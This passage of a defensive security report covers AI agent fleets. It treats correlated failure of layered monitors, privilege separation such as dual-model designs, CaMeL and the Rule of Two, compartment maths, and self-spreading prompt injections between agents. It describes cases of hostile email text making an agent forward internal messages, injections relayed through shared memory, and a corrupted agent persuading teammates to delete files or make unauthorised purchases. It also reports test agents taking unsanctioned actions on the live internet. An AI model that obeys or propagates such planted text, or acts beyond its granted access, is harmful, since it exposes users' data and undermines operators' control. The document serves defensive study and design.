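The students made some of the same mistakes without copying one another. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They limited their conclusion to this one program. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to supporters of the method who disputed the experiment.

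AI defences that work in similar ways also tend to fail together. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of 174 fixed rules and several AI judges, which are language models that approve or block actions, on 560 dangerous agent actions. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. But when two judges each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the expected 1.1%.

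Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem, as a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek together stopped only as many actions as 1.26 independent layers would. Combining rules with judges looks more promising, but Yang did not establish that the two fail independently. No attacker adapted to the defences, and the developers had used some of the test cases to improve the rules. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions on a set of cloud-computing tasks they were not designed for.

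People also tend to miss what the classifier misses. In Anthropic's approval study, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. Adding human approval after the classifier would therefore have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Common failure limits what any number of layers can achieve. Suppose that a share c of the attacks that beat the model also beat every other layer, while the layers stop the remaining attacks independently. The overall success rate is then

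p₀ × (c + (1 − c) × b^L)

Adding layers shrinks the second term but not the first, so the success rate cannot fall below p₀c. The table shows the effect for the company with 1,000 instances, assuming a model rate of 0.1% and layers that each cut success fivefold.

| Further layers | Yearly risk if layers are independent | Yearly risk if 1% of successful attacks beat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
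| 2 | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| 8 | Less than 0.001% | 1.8% |

The shared weakness adds little to the risk with two layers but accounts for nearly all of it with six. The company cannot reach its 1% goal by adding more layers of this kind. With 10,000 instances and ten times as many hostile exposures, its yearly risk would stay at about 17% or more however many layers it added. To meet its goal, the company must keep the share of successful attacks that beat every layer below 0.55% for 1,000 instances and below 0.055% for 10,000. The logarithmic rule therefore stops working once the fleet is large enough, unless new layers also catch attacks that beat all the old ones.

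### Test the layers together

A company cannot confirm with a modest test that its layers of defence fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for separately written programs at very low failure rates. The company can instead measure how often attacks beat the whole system.

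A developer could first collect attacks that succeed against the model alone, then rerun them with every layer switched on. If 0.1% of attacks succeed against the model alone, no more than 0.55% of the collected attacks may still succeed if the system is to meet the target. By the rule of three, 545 distinct attacks with no successes would support that figure. Testing the full system without first selecting attacks that beat the model would take 545,000 attempts.

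An attack that worked once may fail the next time even without the extra layers, so the company should also rerun each attack with the layers off. If only half work again, the company needs about 1,090 attacks instead of 545. Finding that many attacks that beat a robust model is hard, and attacks borrowed from a weaker model may be easier for the other layers to catch. The shortcut's result also depends on the 0.1% rate being right.

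To find out which layers share weaknesses, the company should record every layer's decision on every attack, even after another layer has blocked it. For two layers with bypass rates b₁ and b₂, the share of attacks that beat both is

b₁b₂ + ρ√(b₁(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer has a 20% bypass rate and ρ is 0, attacks beat both 4% of the time. Yang found a median correlation of 0.43 between AI judges when a referral to a person counted as a miss. At that correlation, attacks would beat both layers 10.9% of the time, so two fivefold reductions would combine into about a ninefold one instead of a 25-fold one.

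A high correlation between two layers' failures can also mean that neither layer does anything. Two of Alotaibi and Ahmed's defences failed on exactly the same prompts because neither blocked any of the 800 they received. Developers can check for this by running the same attacks on an unprotected model.

Testers should run adaptive attacks on the assembled system, not just replay old attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences they tested, although developers had originally reported success rates near zero for the majority.

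Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the result of such a test with a prediction based on testing each layer separately. They counted the harmful requests for which an attacker had beaten all six layers one at a time, and predicted that attacks on the combined system would succeed 47% of the time. The actual rate was 57%, compared with 65% for the best single layer. Combining the layers therefore helped less than half as much as predicted. These were jailbreaks on an old model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to agents.

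The false-alarm rate also needs to be tested with all the layers running together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed added a seventh layer, the combined system failed to answer 83% of harmless test prompts. At least one layer had refused 60% of the test prompts when tested alone, so the remaining 23% were prompts that no layer had refused on its own. Some layers change the prompt or the model's response, which can make another layer or the model itself refuse.

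Results can also depend on whether testers count a referral to a person as a block, as five of Yang's conclusions did. The company should count a referral as a block only if the reviewer refuses the action, which Anthropic's testers seldom did.

Before paying for another layer, the company should measure how many attacks it catches that the existing layers miss. Yang added one layer at a time to each possible group of three AI judges and counted every referral as a miss. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22. An extra set of rules for cloud systems reduced the rules' own miss rate by 20%, but it caught nothing that the three judges and the original rules had all missed.

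## Divide privileges so that one compromised agent can do little

The company in the running example can also limit what attacks achieve when they beat every layer of defence, since adding more layers does not help against them. If the agent that reads a hostile email can neither send messages nor change anything, the attacker can do little more than make it write a misleading summary.

### Least privilege and privilege separation

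*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems, since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. One principle, least privilege, means giving each program and user only the access needed for the job. This limits the damage mistakes do, but does not prevent them.

Another principle is that a program should have no access until someone grants it. If an administrator forgets to grant access that the program needs, the program fails and somebody soon notices. If the system instead allows everything except a list of exclusions, a missing exclusion may go unnoticed in ordinary use.

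Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended requiring two keys for important actions, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes, so that deceiving one key-holder is not enough. Two copies of the same agent would make poor key-holders, because an email that fools one will often fool the other.

Least privilege is hard to apply when a single program needs a lot of access. OpenSSH, which people use to log in to servers remotely, used to need full control of the machine throughout each session, even while processing data from strangers who had not yet logged in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split it into two parts, a technique called privilege separation. One part handles the network traffic and has almost no access. For anything that requires more access, such as a password check, it sends a request to the second part, the monitor. The monitor accepts only a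 short list of requests and shuts down if it receives any other.

The monitor keeps the server's secret key, so the exposed part can ask for a signature made with the key but cannot copy it. Similarly, an agent could ask a mail service to send a message without holding the mailbox password.

After Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH into privileged and unprivileged parts, two thirds of its code ran without special access. They changed about 2% of the existing lines, added some 3,000 new ones and measured no significant slowdown. The new design limited the damage from several serious flaws in earlier versions, including some that nobody knew about when they built it. But an agent is harder to divide this way, because its work is less predictable than logging in, which takes only a few privileged operations in a predictable order.

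### A planner and a reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a similar split for agents. A planner takes instructions from the user and can use tools, but never reads text from outsiders. A reader processes that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, carries out the planner's requests and passes material to the reader.

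In the earlier example, an email's hidden text tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. An undivided agent can search the mailbox and send messages, so if the attack works, it forwards those internal messages. A divided agent asked to summarise the inbox works as follows.

1. The planner reads the user's request and asks the controller to fetch the latest emails.
2. The controller fetches them and stores them under a label. It gives the planner the label but not the text.
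3. The planner asks for a summary of whatever is stored under that label.
4. The reader receives the emails, including the hidden text. The attack may work on the reader, but the reader has no means of forwarding anything.
5. The controller stores the summary under a second label and displays it to the user when the planner asks for this.

The hidden text cannot add a forwarding step because the planner never sees it. The attacker can still influence the summary, for example by making it omit an urgent message. Willison warns that the summary could also persuade users to copy their own data and hand it over.

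The controller may show the reader's output to the planner only if ordinary software can check it first, for instance by confirming that it is one of a fixed set of categories. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection also fails if a single programming mistake lets outside text reach the planner.

### Tracking where data came from

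The dual-model pattern leaves a gap when the user's request involves sending something. For example, a user might ask the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's latest email. The planner includes a sending step, and the reader extracts the address. A manipulated reader may return the attacker's address instead. The planner handles only a label for the address, so it sends the report to the wrong person.

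CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this gap. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Separate software, called the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its source and checks these tags against rules before each tool call. The rules are ordinary code, so no text can create an exception to them.

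*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the reader extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it, so a rule can block the message or require the user's approval. Another rule could forbid sending anything derived from private data to anyone who has no right to read it.

An attacker can still influence what a CaMeL agent does within its plan. If the program takes one action when an email mentions a refund and another when it does not, whoever writes the email can choose between them. But they can choose only among actions that the planner wrote before the agent read the email.

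### Simpler restrictions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to restrict agents. All six are meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering a consequential action once an agent has read it.

| Pattern | Restriction | What a hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing, if it arrives in the results |
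| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A planner uses tools and a reader handles outside text | Change the values that the planner handles by label |
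| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion, if it was in the request |

Map-reduce suits a company that processes many invoices. A model without tools checks each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Another agent then emails the matching files to the accounts department. At most, a hostile file will be wrongly treated as an invoice, which its sender could have achieved by attaching a fake invoice.

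Some tasks remain risky under several of these patterns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. If the sender is an attacker, the plan already includes searching the user's mail and replying to the attacker. Hidden text in the email could make the model that reads it include private information in the reply, and neither a fixed plan nor the dual-model pattern would prevent this. A CaMeL rule against sending private data to outsiders would prevent the leak, but it would also block many legitimate replies, because a useful answer to a customer often contains internal information.

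Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple check that does not require a particular design. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of the following properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- it processes untrustworthy text;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email agent that can read untrusted messages, access private data and send mail freely can leak the inbox. Meta suggests letting it read only messages from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The company in the running example cannot use the first option because its agents exist to read documents from outside, so it has to restrict access to private data or outgoing messages.

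Human approval is the weakest way to satisfy the rule. Meta itself warns that users may confirm requests blindly, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

Restricting access also loosens the robustness target. Suppose only one document in 20 needs an agent with all three properties, and the company restricts the agents that read the rest so that they cannot cause a serious breach. If hostile documents are spread evenly, only about 91 of the 1,825 yearly hostile exposures still count. The target for the unrestricted agents then rises from 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. By the rule of three, supporting the new target would take about 27,000 attempts without a successful manipulation, down from 545,000. However, if the unrestricted agents handle the most valuable work, attackers may aim at them, and the number of exposures will fall less.

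### Security gained and usefulness lost

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured both sides of this trade-off. To measure security, they used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and divided each task's tools among several cooperating agents. They then ran 949 attack cases against each of five models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent |
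|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Every remaining success involved text passing from one agent to another, and an extended version of CaMeL that protects those messages stopped them all. Peters-Gill and colleagues used no rules about data, so the improvement came only from fixing the plan in advance. But the attacks were not adaptive, and zero successes in 949 cases supports an upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate, so the experiment alone cannot show that CaMeL meets a target of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. The design is stronger evidence because it prevents hostile text from adding an action as long as the software works correctly.

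CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, it reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and about 27 points for the other three. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If the first search showed that another was needed, a CaMeL agent, unlike an ordinary one, could add it only if its program already allowed for it. The planner also had to know in advance what each tool's output would look like, so the researchers had to document every tool. A company would have to do the same, once for each tool.

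Speed is another cost. In the tests in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL ran significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

Weakening the separation can help agents complete more tasks, but it also lets attacks through. *CapLite* (2026) describes a divided design for small models that completed only 25.6% of normal tasks. Removing the component that checks actions raised this by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4%) then succeeded, including at least one on each of the eight models. At that rate, the company's 1,825 hostile exposures would produce about 26 successful attacks a year. Letting the planner add actions after it had read outside text allowed 53 attacks to succeed.

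A company can avoid much of the burden by dividing privileges only for the agents that need it. An agent that summarises public web pages and has no other access gains little from CaMeL. To find the agents that do need it, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests asking what the most serious thing is that each agent could complete before another independent decision is required. For an agent that drafts replies for a person to send, the answer could still be a data leak, because approving outgoing mail does not protect data that can leave by another route.

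### Compartments in a fleet of 1,000

Besides restricting each agent, a company can divide its agents into isolated groups, so that compromising one agent exposes only its own group's data and access. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least common mechanism", that users should share as little machinery as possible because anything shared can carry information between them.

Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. In the running example, this corresponds to an attack success rate of about 0.055% per attempt. The company splits everything it could lose equally among its compartments, and an attacker who compromises any agent takes everything in that agent's compartment. With n agents, k compartments and a yearly chance p for each agent, the expected share lost is

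1 − (1 − p)^(n/k)

This is the familiar formula for at least one success, applied to the n/k agents in one compartment.

| Compartments | Agents in each | Expected share lost in a year | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 63% |

Compartments also make very large losses rare. The company has a 63% chance of losing everything if everything is shared, but a 0.13% chance of losing half or more if it uses ten compartments.

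The chance of at least one incident stays at 63% because the same agents still read the same hostile texts. Compartments therefore help a company that can survive losing one, but not a company that treats any leak as a serious breach, as a hospital might. If the company in the running example has ten compartments and counts only the loss of two or more in a year as serious, its target loosens from 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting that target would take about 35,000 clean attempts.

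As the fleet grows, the company should add compartments and keep the size of each one fixed. If the fleet grows to 10,000 agents but still has ten compartments, each will contain 1,000 agents and the expected loss will return to 63% of the total. With 100 compartments of 100 agents, the expected loss stays at 9.5%.

### When one attack works on half the copies

These figures change greatly if agents fail together. Suppose attackers run one campaign a year against the whole fleet, with a 0.2% chance of success, and a successful campaign compromises a random half of the agents. Each agent's yearly chance of compromise is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one incident falls from 63% to 0.2%.

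If the agents share everything, a successful campaign takes all of it, so the expected loss is 0.2% of the total. If each agent has its own compartment, a successful campaign takes half, and the expected loss is 0.1%. Complete separation now only halves the expected loss, whereas it reduced the loss more than 600-fold when failures were independent.

Larger compartments give almost no protection in this case. With ten compartments of 100 agents, a campaign that compromises half the fleet is practically certain to compromise at least one agent in every compartment. Even with ten agents per compartment, it reaches 99.9% of the compartments. With two per compartment, it reaches 75%, and the expected loss is 0.15%.

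Compartments work better if their boundaries follow the agents' shared weaknesses. Suppose the vulnerable half of the fleet runs an older model and the other half runs a newer one. If the company gives each model its own compartment, two compartments give the same 0.1% as a thousand would. If it mixes the models within each compartment, the attacker has a way into every compartment.

Narrower access reduces the loss whether agents fail together or separately. If each agent can open only a tenth of its user's data, such as recent messages instead of a full archive, the expected loss with complete separation falls from 0.1% to 0.01% in both cases. If agents that read outside text cannot send anything out, the campaign cannot steal data through them, however many it manipulates. Splitting copies limits the damage when one agent fails alone, but when half the fleet fails on the same day, only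 narrower access reduces the loss from each agent.

### How separation fails in practice

Giving several agents the same credential is the most direct way to undo the compartments planned for a system. If 100 mailbox agents log in through one service account that can open every mailbox, they form a single compartment. OpenAI advises companies to give each task its own short-lived credential, limited to one purpose, and to have the affected system check permissions itself. For example, a payment system should enforce its own spending limit, so that the limit holds even if the agent has been manipulated.

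Shared keys have already caused problems at AI companies. In August 2026, Willison described research showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each used one encryption key for the hidden reasoning of every model in a family. Researchers could recover a stronger model's reasoning by attacking a weaker model that accepted the same encrypted reasoning. The attacks stopped working after the researchers told the developers. A fleet in which robust and weak agents share a credential has the same problem, although this research didn't involve an agent fleet.

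Memory can connect otherwise separate sessions. The Rule of Two applies to one session, on the assumption that a new session starts without any untrusted text. If an agent saves notes from a hostile email and loads them the next day, that assumption is false. Memory also gives a compromised session access to information from earlier ones. OpenAI therefore recommends isolating and reviewing anything that persists between tasks.

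In a case from July 2026, Anthropic had restricted which addresses Claude's web-reading tool could open, so that a hostile page could not use the tool to send out private data, but the rule allowed more addresses than necessary. Willison reports that a researcher, Ayush Paul, used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier conversations. Anthropic closed the gap by narrowing the rule. It did not have to retrain the model, and the new restriction holds even if a page manipulates the model completely.

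Convenience settings can widen access too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold found a flaw that let other browser extensions make Claude for Chrome read a user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default but critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because the agent then read the data silently. This was a flaw in the extension, not a prompt injection, but how much it exposed depended on what the user had allowed the agent to do.

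Broad access is dangerous even without an attacker. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested agents on cybersecurity challenges, deliberately giving them access to the open internet, with the developers' filters switched off. Willison reports that in 19 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, in some cases against real people and organisations. The institute knew of no real harm. An isolated network would have confined these actions to the test.

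Access tends to grow after the first review. OpenAI notes that an update can give a read-only connection the ability to make changes, and that two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. It recommends blocking new abilities until someone has reviewed them, which follows the 1975 principle of no access by default.

### Better models or narrower access

Developers and security researchers disagree about how much of this is still necessary. Anthropic has argued that training and automatic checks have nearly solved the problem for its coding agent. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Some test results support this view. No attack on a Claude model succeeded in Trajectory Labs' test, and Fable 5.1 resists known attacks better than Fable 5 did. In the CaMeL experiment, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any separation,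 so adding separation brought no measurable gain in security.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that defences inside the model are unlikely to be dependable against powerful attackers, and that designers should assume parts of the system will fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, noting that image-recognition systems remain vulnerable to manipulated pictures after more than ten years of research. Willison accepts that models have become much harder to manipulate, but still would not deploy one where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

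In 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on it that he said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions hidden in a page. This strengthens the case for narrow access, because training a model to ignore hidden instructions would not have prevented the attack, but an isolated environment without valuable data would have limited the damage.

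Separation can also fail. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes loses track of where a value came from and treats it as trusted even though it depends on untrusted text. Every copy runs the same interpreter, so the flaw affects them all. But programmers can find it by inspecting ordinary code and then fix it for every copy, whereas nobody can yet inspect a language model and confirm that no email will manipulate it.

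The disagreement matters less once the company knows how much each agent could lose. If an agent can expose only one mailbox and the company can tolerate losing several a year, known attacks already succeed rarely enough against Fable 5.1, provided that attacks are independent. Giving up 13 points of usefulness to use CaMeL may then not be worthwhile until the company has reason to expect widely sent attacks, which would require a stricter target. For an agent that can open the whole customer database, no published test comes close to showing that the target can be met, so the company should first remove access and then divide the dangerous work that remains.

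Better models also lose less usefulness when their privileges are divided. Under CaMeL, the strongest models lost about half as much as the others did, probably because they wrote better plans. Training the reader in a divided agent also helps, since a manipulated reader can still return a false summary or a wrong invoice amount. A company that upgrades its model can use the improvement to divide more of its agents instead of giving them wider access.

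## Stop a compromise from passing between agents

Dividing a fleet into compartments limits the damage only if a compromised agent cannot manipulate agents in other compartments. Agents that work together read one another's messages, notes and files, so an attacker who takes over one may reach others that never open a document from outside. One successful attack might then compromise two or three agents or most of the fleet, depending on how many others each compromised agent reaches and how often it succeeds in manipulating them.

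### How hostile text reaches another agent

Suppose one of the company's agents reads an invoice that contains an attacker's hidden instruction. The agent might copy the instruction into an email to another agent, save it in a memory that several agents share, or include it in a report that a colleague's agent opens a week later. It might also delegate part of its work and put the instruction in the task description. Delegation is especially risky because the receiving agent normally gets its instructions from the task description.

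On each of these routes, one agent has to pass the text on in a form that still works, and another has to act on it. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured these steps separately in 950 runs with five models, including 256 runs without an attack. Each hostile text contained a unique code, so Wang could see whether an agent had read the text, saved it, passed it on or carried out the attacker's request.

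In the relay test, one agent saved a summary of a hostile web page in a shared memory, and a second agent used the summary to send a report. The attack succeeded in all eight runs with GPT-4o-mini, all eight with DeepSeek Chat and three of 20 with GPT-5-mini. It failed in all 40 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left the hostile text out of their summaries. By the rule of three, 40 runs without a successful attack give a 95% upper bound of about 7.5% on the attack's success rate.

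Every hostile text that got into the shared memory succeeded, so the summary was the only step that stopped any of them. A company can therefore protect many agents by putting its most robust model where outside text first enters a shared memory.

Wang's other results show that testing only one route can miss a vulnerability. DeepSeek Chat ignored hostile text in all 24 runs in which Wang planted it directly in memory, but the attack succeeded in all eight runs in which another copy had saved it there. Wang also tried three filters, separately and together, and none stopped a relay attack on GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek Chat. Wang attributes this mainly to the filters inspecting channels other than the one the attack used.

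### When an outbreak dies out

Epidemiologists describe the early spread of a disease with a branching process, and the same model works for agents. Suppose each compromised agent passes hostile text to k others, and each of those falls for it and passes it on with probability q. The first case then causes kq further cases on average, those cause (kq)² more, and so on. If kq is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and the expected total, including the first case, is

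1 + kq + (kq)² + … = 1/(1 − kq)

The total is 2 when kq is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If kq is above 1, each round is larger than the last on average, and the outbreak can continue until it runs out of agents or someone stops it.

The threshold does not depend on the size of the fleet, as long as each agent has the same number of contacts. Fleet size determines how many first cases there are and how far an outbreak can spread. The table shows this for the running example, with an attack success rate of 0.1% for text from outside.

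| kq | Compromised agents, 1,000 instances | Compromised agents, 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no spread) | About 2 a year | About 18 a year |
| 0.5 | About 4 a year | About 37 a year |
| 0.9 | About 18 a year | About 180 a year |
| 1.5 | About 580 in each large outbreak | About 5,800 in each large outbreak |

The last row assumes that each compromised agent writes to three others at random and that each recipient has a 50% chance of being compromised. About a quarter of outbreaks then die out early by chance. The rest compromise about 58% of the fleet.

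The attack success rate is too low an estimate of q, because a text that spreads has already fooled one copy and is therefore much more likely than an average attack to fool the next. At q = 0.5, which is consistent with the Arena's reruns, three unfiltered contacts per compromised agent are enough for the number of compromised agents to grow. Many attacks will spread less well, because the text must also make each agent pass it on.

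Spread also changes the robustness target. If each agent can open only its own user's mailbox and kq is 0.5, the company has to halve its attack success rate to keep the expected number of lost mailboxes the same. At 0.9, it has to cut the rate to a tenth. Above the threshold, the loss changes from additive to weakest-link, because one successful attack will probably compromise most of the fleet. For a company that considers ten lost mailboxes a year serious, the target falls from 0.23% to about 0.0007% when kq is 1.5, which is more than 300 times stricter, even though no agent has gained any new access.

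### Which contacts to count

The number k includes every agent that reads the hostile text while its sender is compromised. If an agent writes to three different colleagues a day and stays compromised for ten days, k is 30, so q must be below about 3%. *AgentWorm* (2026) models agents with five contacts per cycle and finds that if operators clean up 5% of compromised agents per cycle, the reproduction number (the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise) is between 21 and 32. By the same formula, it would still be between about 1.6 and 2.4 if operators cleaned up half of them per cycle.

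Shared resources can make k grow with the fleet. If all 1,000 agents read the same memory, one hostile entry reaches 999 others, and q has to be below about 0.1% to prevent growth. With 10,000 agents, it has to be below 0.01%. The threshold stays fixed as the fleet grows only if the company limits how many agents share each memory or channel.

The average number of contacts can also understate the risk of an outbreak. Suppose 990 agents each write to one colleague and ten coordinators each write to 100. The average is about two contacts, so if q is 10%, kq seems safe at 0.2. But if each coordinator also receives 100 times as many messages as each of the other agents, about half of all messages go to coordinators. An agent that receives a hostile message then has about 51 contacts on average, which makes kq about 5.

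### How far attacks have spread in tests

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a self-spreading prompt, an injection that makes each agent it compromises pass it on. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the prompt moved between email assistants that automatically stored incoming messages and looked them up when writing new ones. Gu and colleagues used a picture instead in *Agent Smith* (2024). *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes that attack as a single manipulated image that set off a self-reinforcing jailbreak across a network of agents. The full title of *Agent Smith* puts the possible reach at one million agents.

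Newer models have the same weakness. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no impact outside simulated tools. The affected agents used GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press report. OpenAI now includes self-copying attacks when training future models.

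*Share-Borne AI Virus* covers assistants that never communicate directly. Each simulated user had an assistant with a private memory and asked it to read, write and edit files that the users exchanged. All the assistants in a simulation ran the same model. In simulations with 30 assistants and three hostile files at the start, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants when they ran GPT-5.6 Luna, and at least 90% when they ran GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

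Assistants that opened a hostile file adopted the attack 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The rate of contact with hostile files limited the spread more, because only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants opened were hostile. Each assistant compromised early in an outbreak passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, which is above the threshold of 1. The outbreaks still grew fairly steadily, by about one assistant every two time steps, so a reproduction number above 1 does not necessarily mean explosive growth.

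More than half of the compromised assistants infected no others, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. In one simulation, 22 of the 30 infections traced back to a single file, which was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after it appeared. Wiping an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have opened the file again.

The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find an attack that spread reliably on GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching another assistant only about 20% of the time. They expect more capable models to make such attacks more expensive but not impossible.

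Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found larger differences between models. In their main experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then kept only their saved files. Agents that had saved the attack in their own standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough for the number of compromised agents to grow. Agents that had saved it in another file passed it on in 17% of meetings and would need about six.

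Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to manipulate as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the spread, even after the researchers tried to develop attacks to overcome it. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, also looked at real activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts at self-spreading text, but none was very successful.

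### One corrupted agent in a team

A compromised agent can also do harm without spreading the compromise, by persuading another agent to do something it cannot do itself. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) introduces a test of this called BAD-ACTS. It has five teams of agents, which respectively plan travel, assist a user, write financial articles, develop software and debate a question. The researchers told one agent to keep playing its role while getting the others to carry out one of 238 harmful actions, such as deleting files or buying something without permission.

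Nöther and colleagues gave each team member a turn as the corrupted agent and counted an action as achieved if any of them succeeded. The share of actions achieved ranged from 40% with Qwen3 to 82% with Llama-70B. Larger models were often less robust, with 76% achieved for GPT-4.1 compared with 62% for GPT-4o-mini. The rates would be lower for a randomly chosen agent, but they are the right ones for an attacker who can choose which agent to compromise.

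Most of the models were more likely to follow an attacker's instruction when it came from another agent than when it came from a tool's output. Attacks through tool output succeeded 14% to 59% of the time. For Llama-70B, the rate was 31%, compared with 82% when the instruction came from another agent. The comparison is uneven because a corrupted agent, unlike a fixed text, can respond to objections. All of these models are old now, so the gap between the two kinds of attack is more informative than the rates themselves.

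### When more agents help

Adding agents can also make a group harder to manipulate. Abedini and colleagues studied groups that discuss a question until each agent settles on an answer. The researchers instructed one agent to keep defending a wrong answer and measured how many of the honest agents' correct answers it had overturned after ten rounds.

The attacker's success depended on its position. In groups of six, it overturned 65% of correct answers when every message passed through it, 33% when all the agents could talk to one another, and 24% when it could talk only to an honest coordinator. Its success generally fell as the groups grew from four agents to eight, but adding agents did not fully offset the advantage of the central position.

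A simple model of opinions explains this. Each agent's opinion is a weighted mix of what it first thought, what it thinks now and what the others say. Let ψ be the weight that honest agents end up giving to the others. An attacker who coordinates a group of N agents then determines a share of the group's average opinion equal to

1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N

The coordinator's share never falls below ψ, however large the group. If ψ is one half, the share is 58% in a group of six and about 50% in a group of 100. If all the agents listen to one another equally, a single attacker's share falls from 31% to 2% between the same two group sizes.

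Adding agents reduces an attacker's influence only if causing harm requires the group's agreement. If a majority of five agents must approve a payment, one compromised agent cannot make it alone. But if any of the five can make the payment, the attacker needs to compromise only one, and each added agent is another possible target. Some teams seem to require agreement but don't, for example when the agents debate a plan and the one that carries it out is free to ignore the decision.

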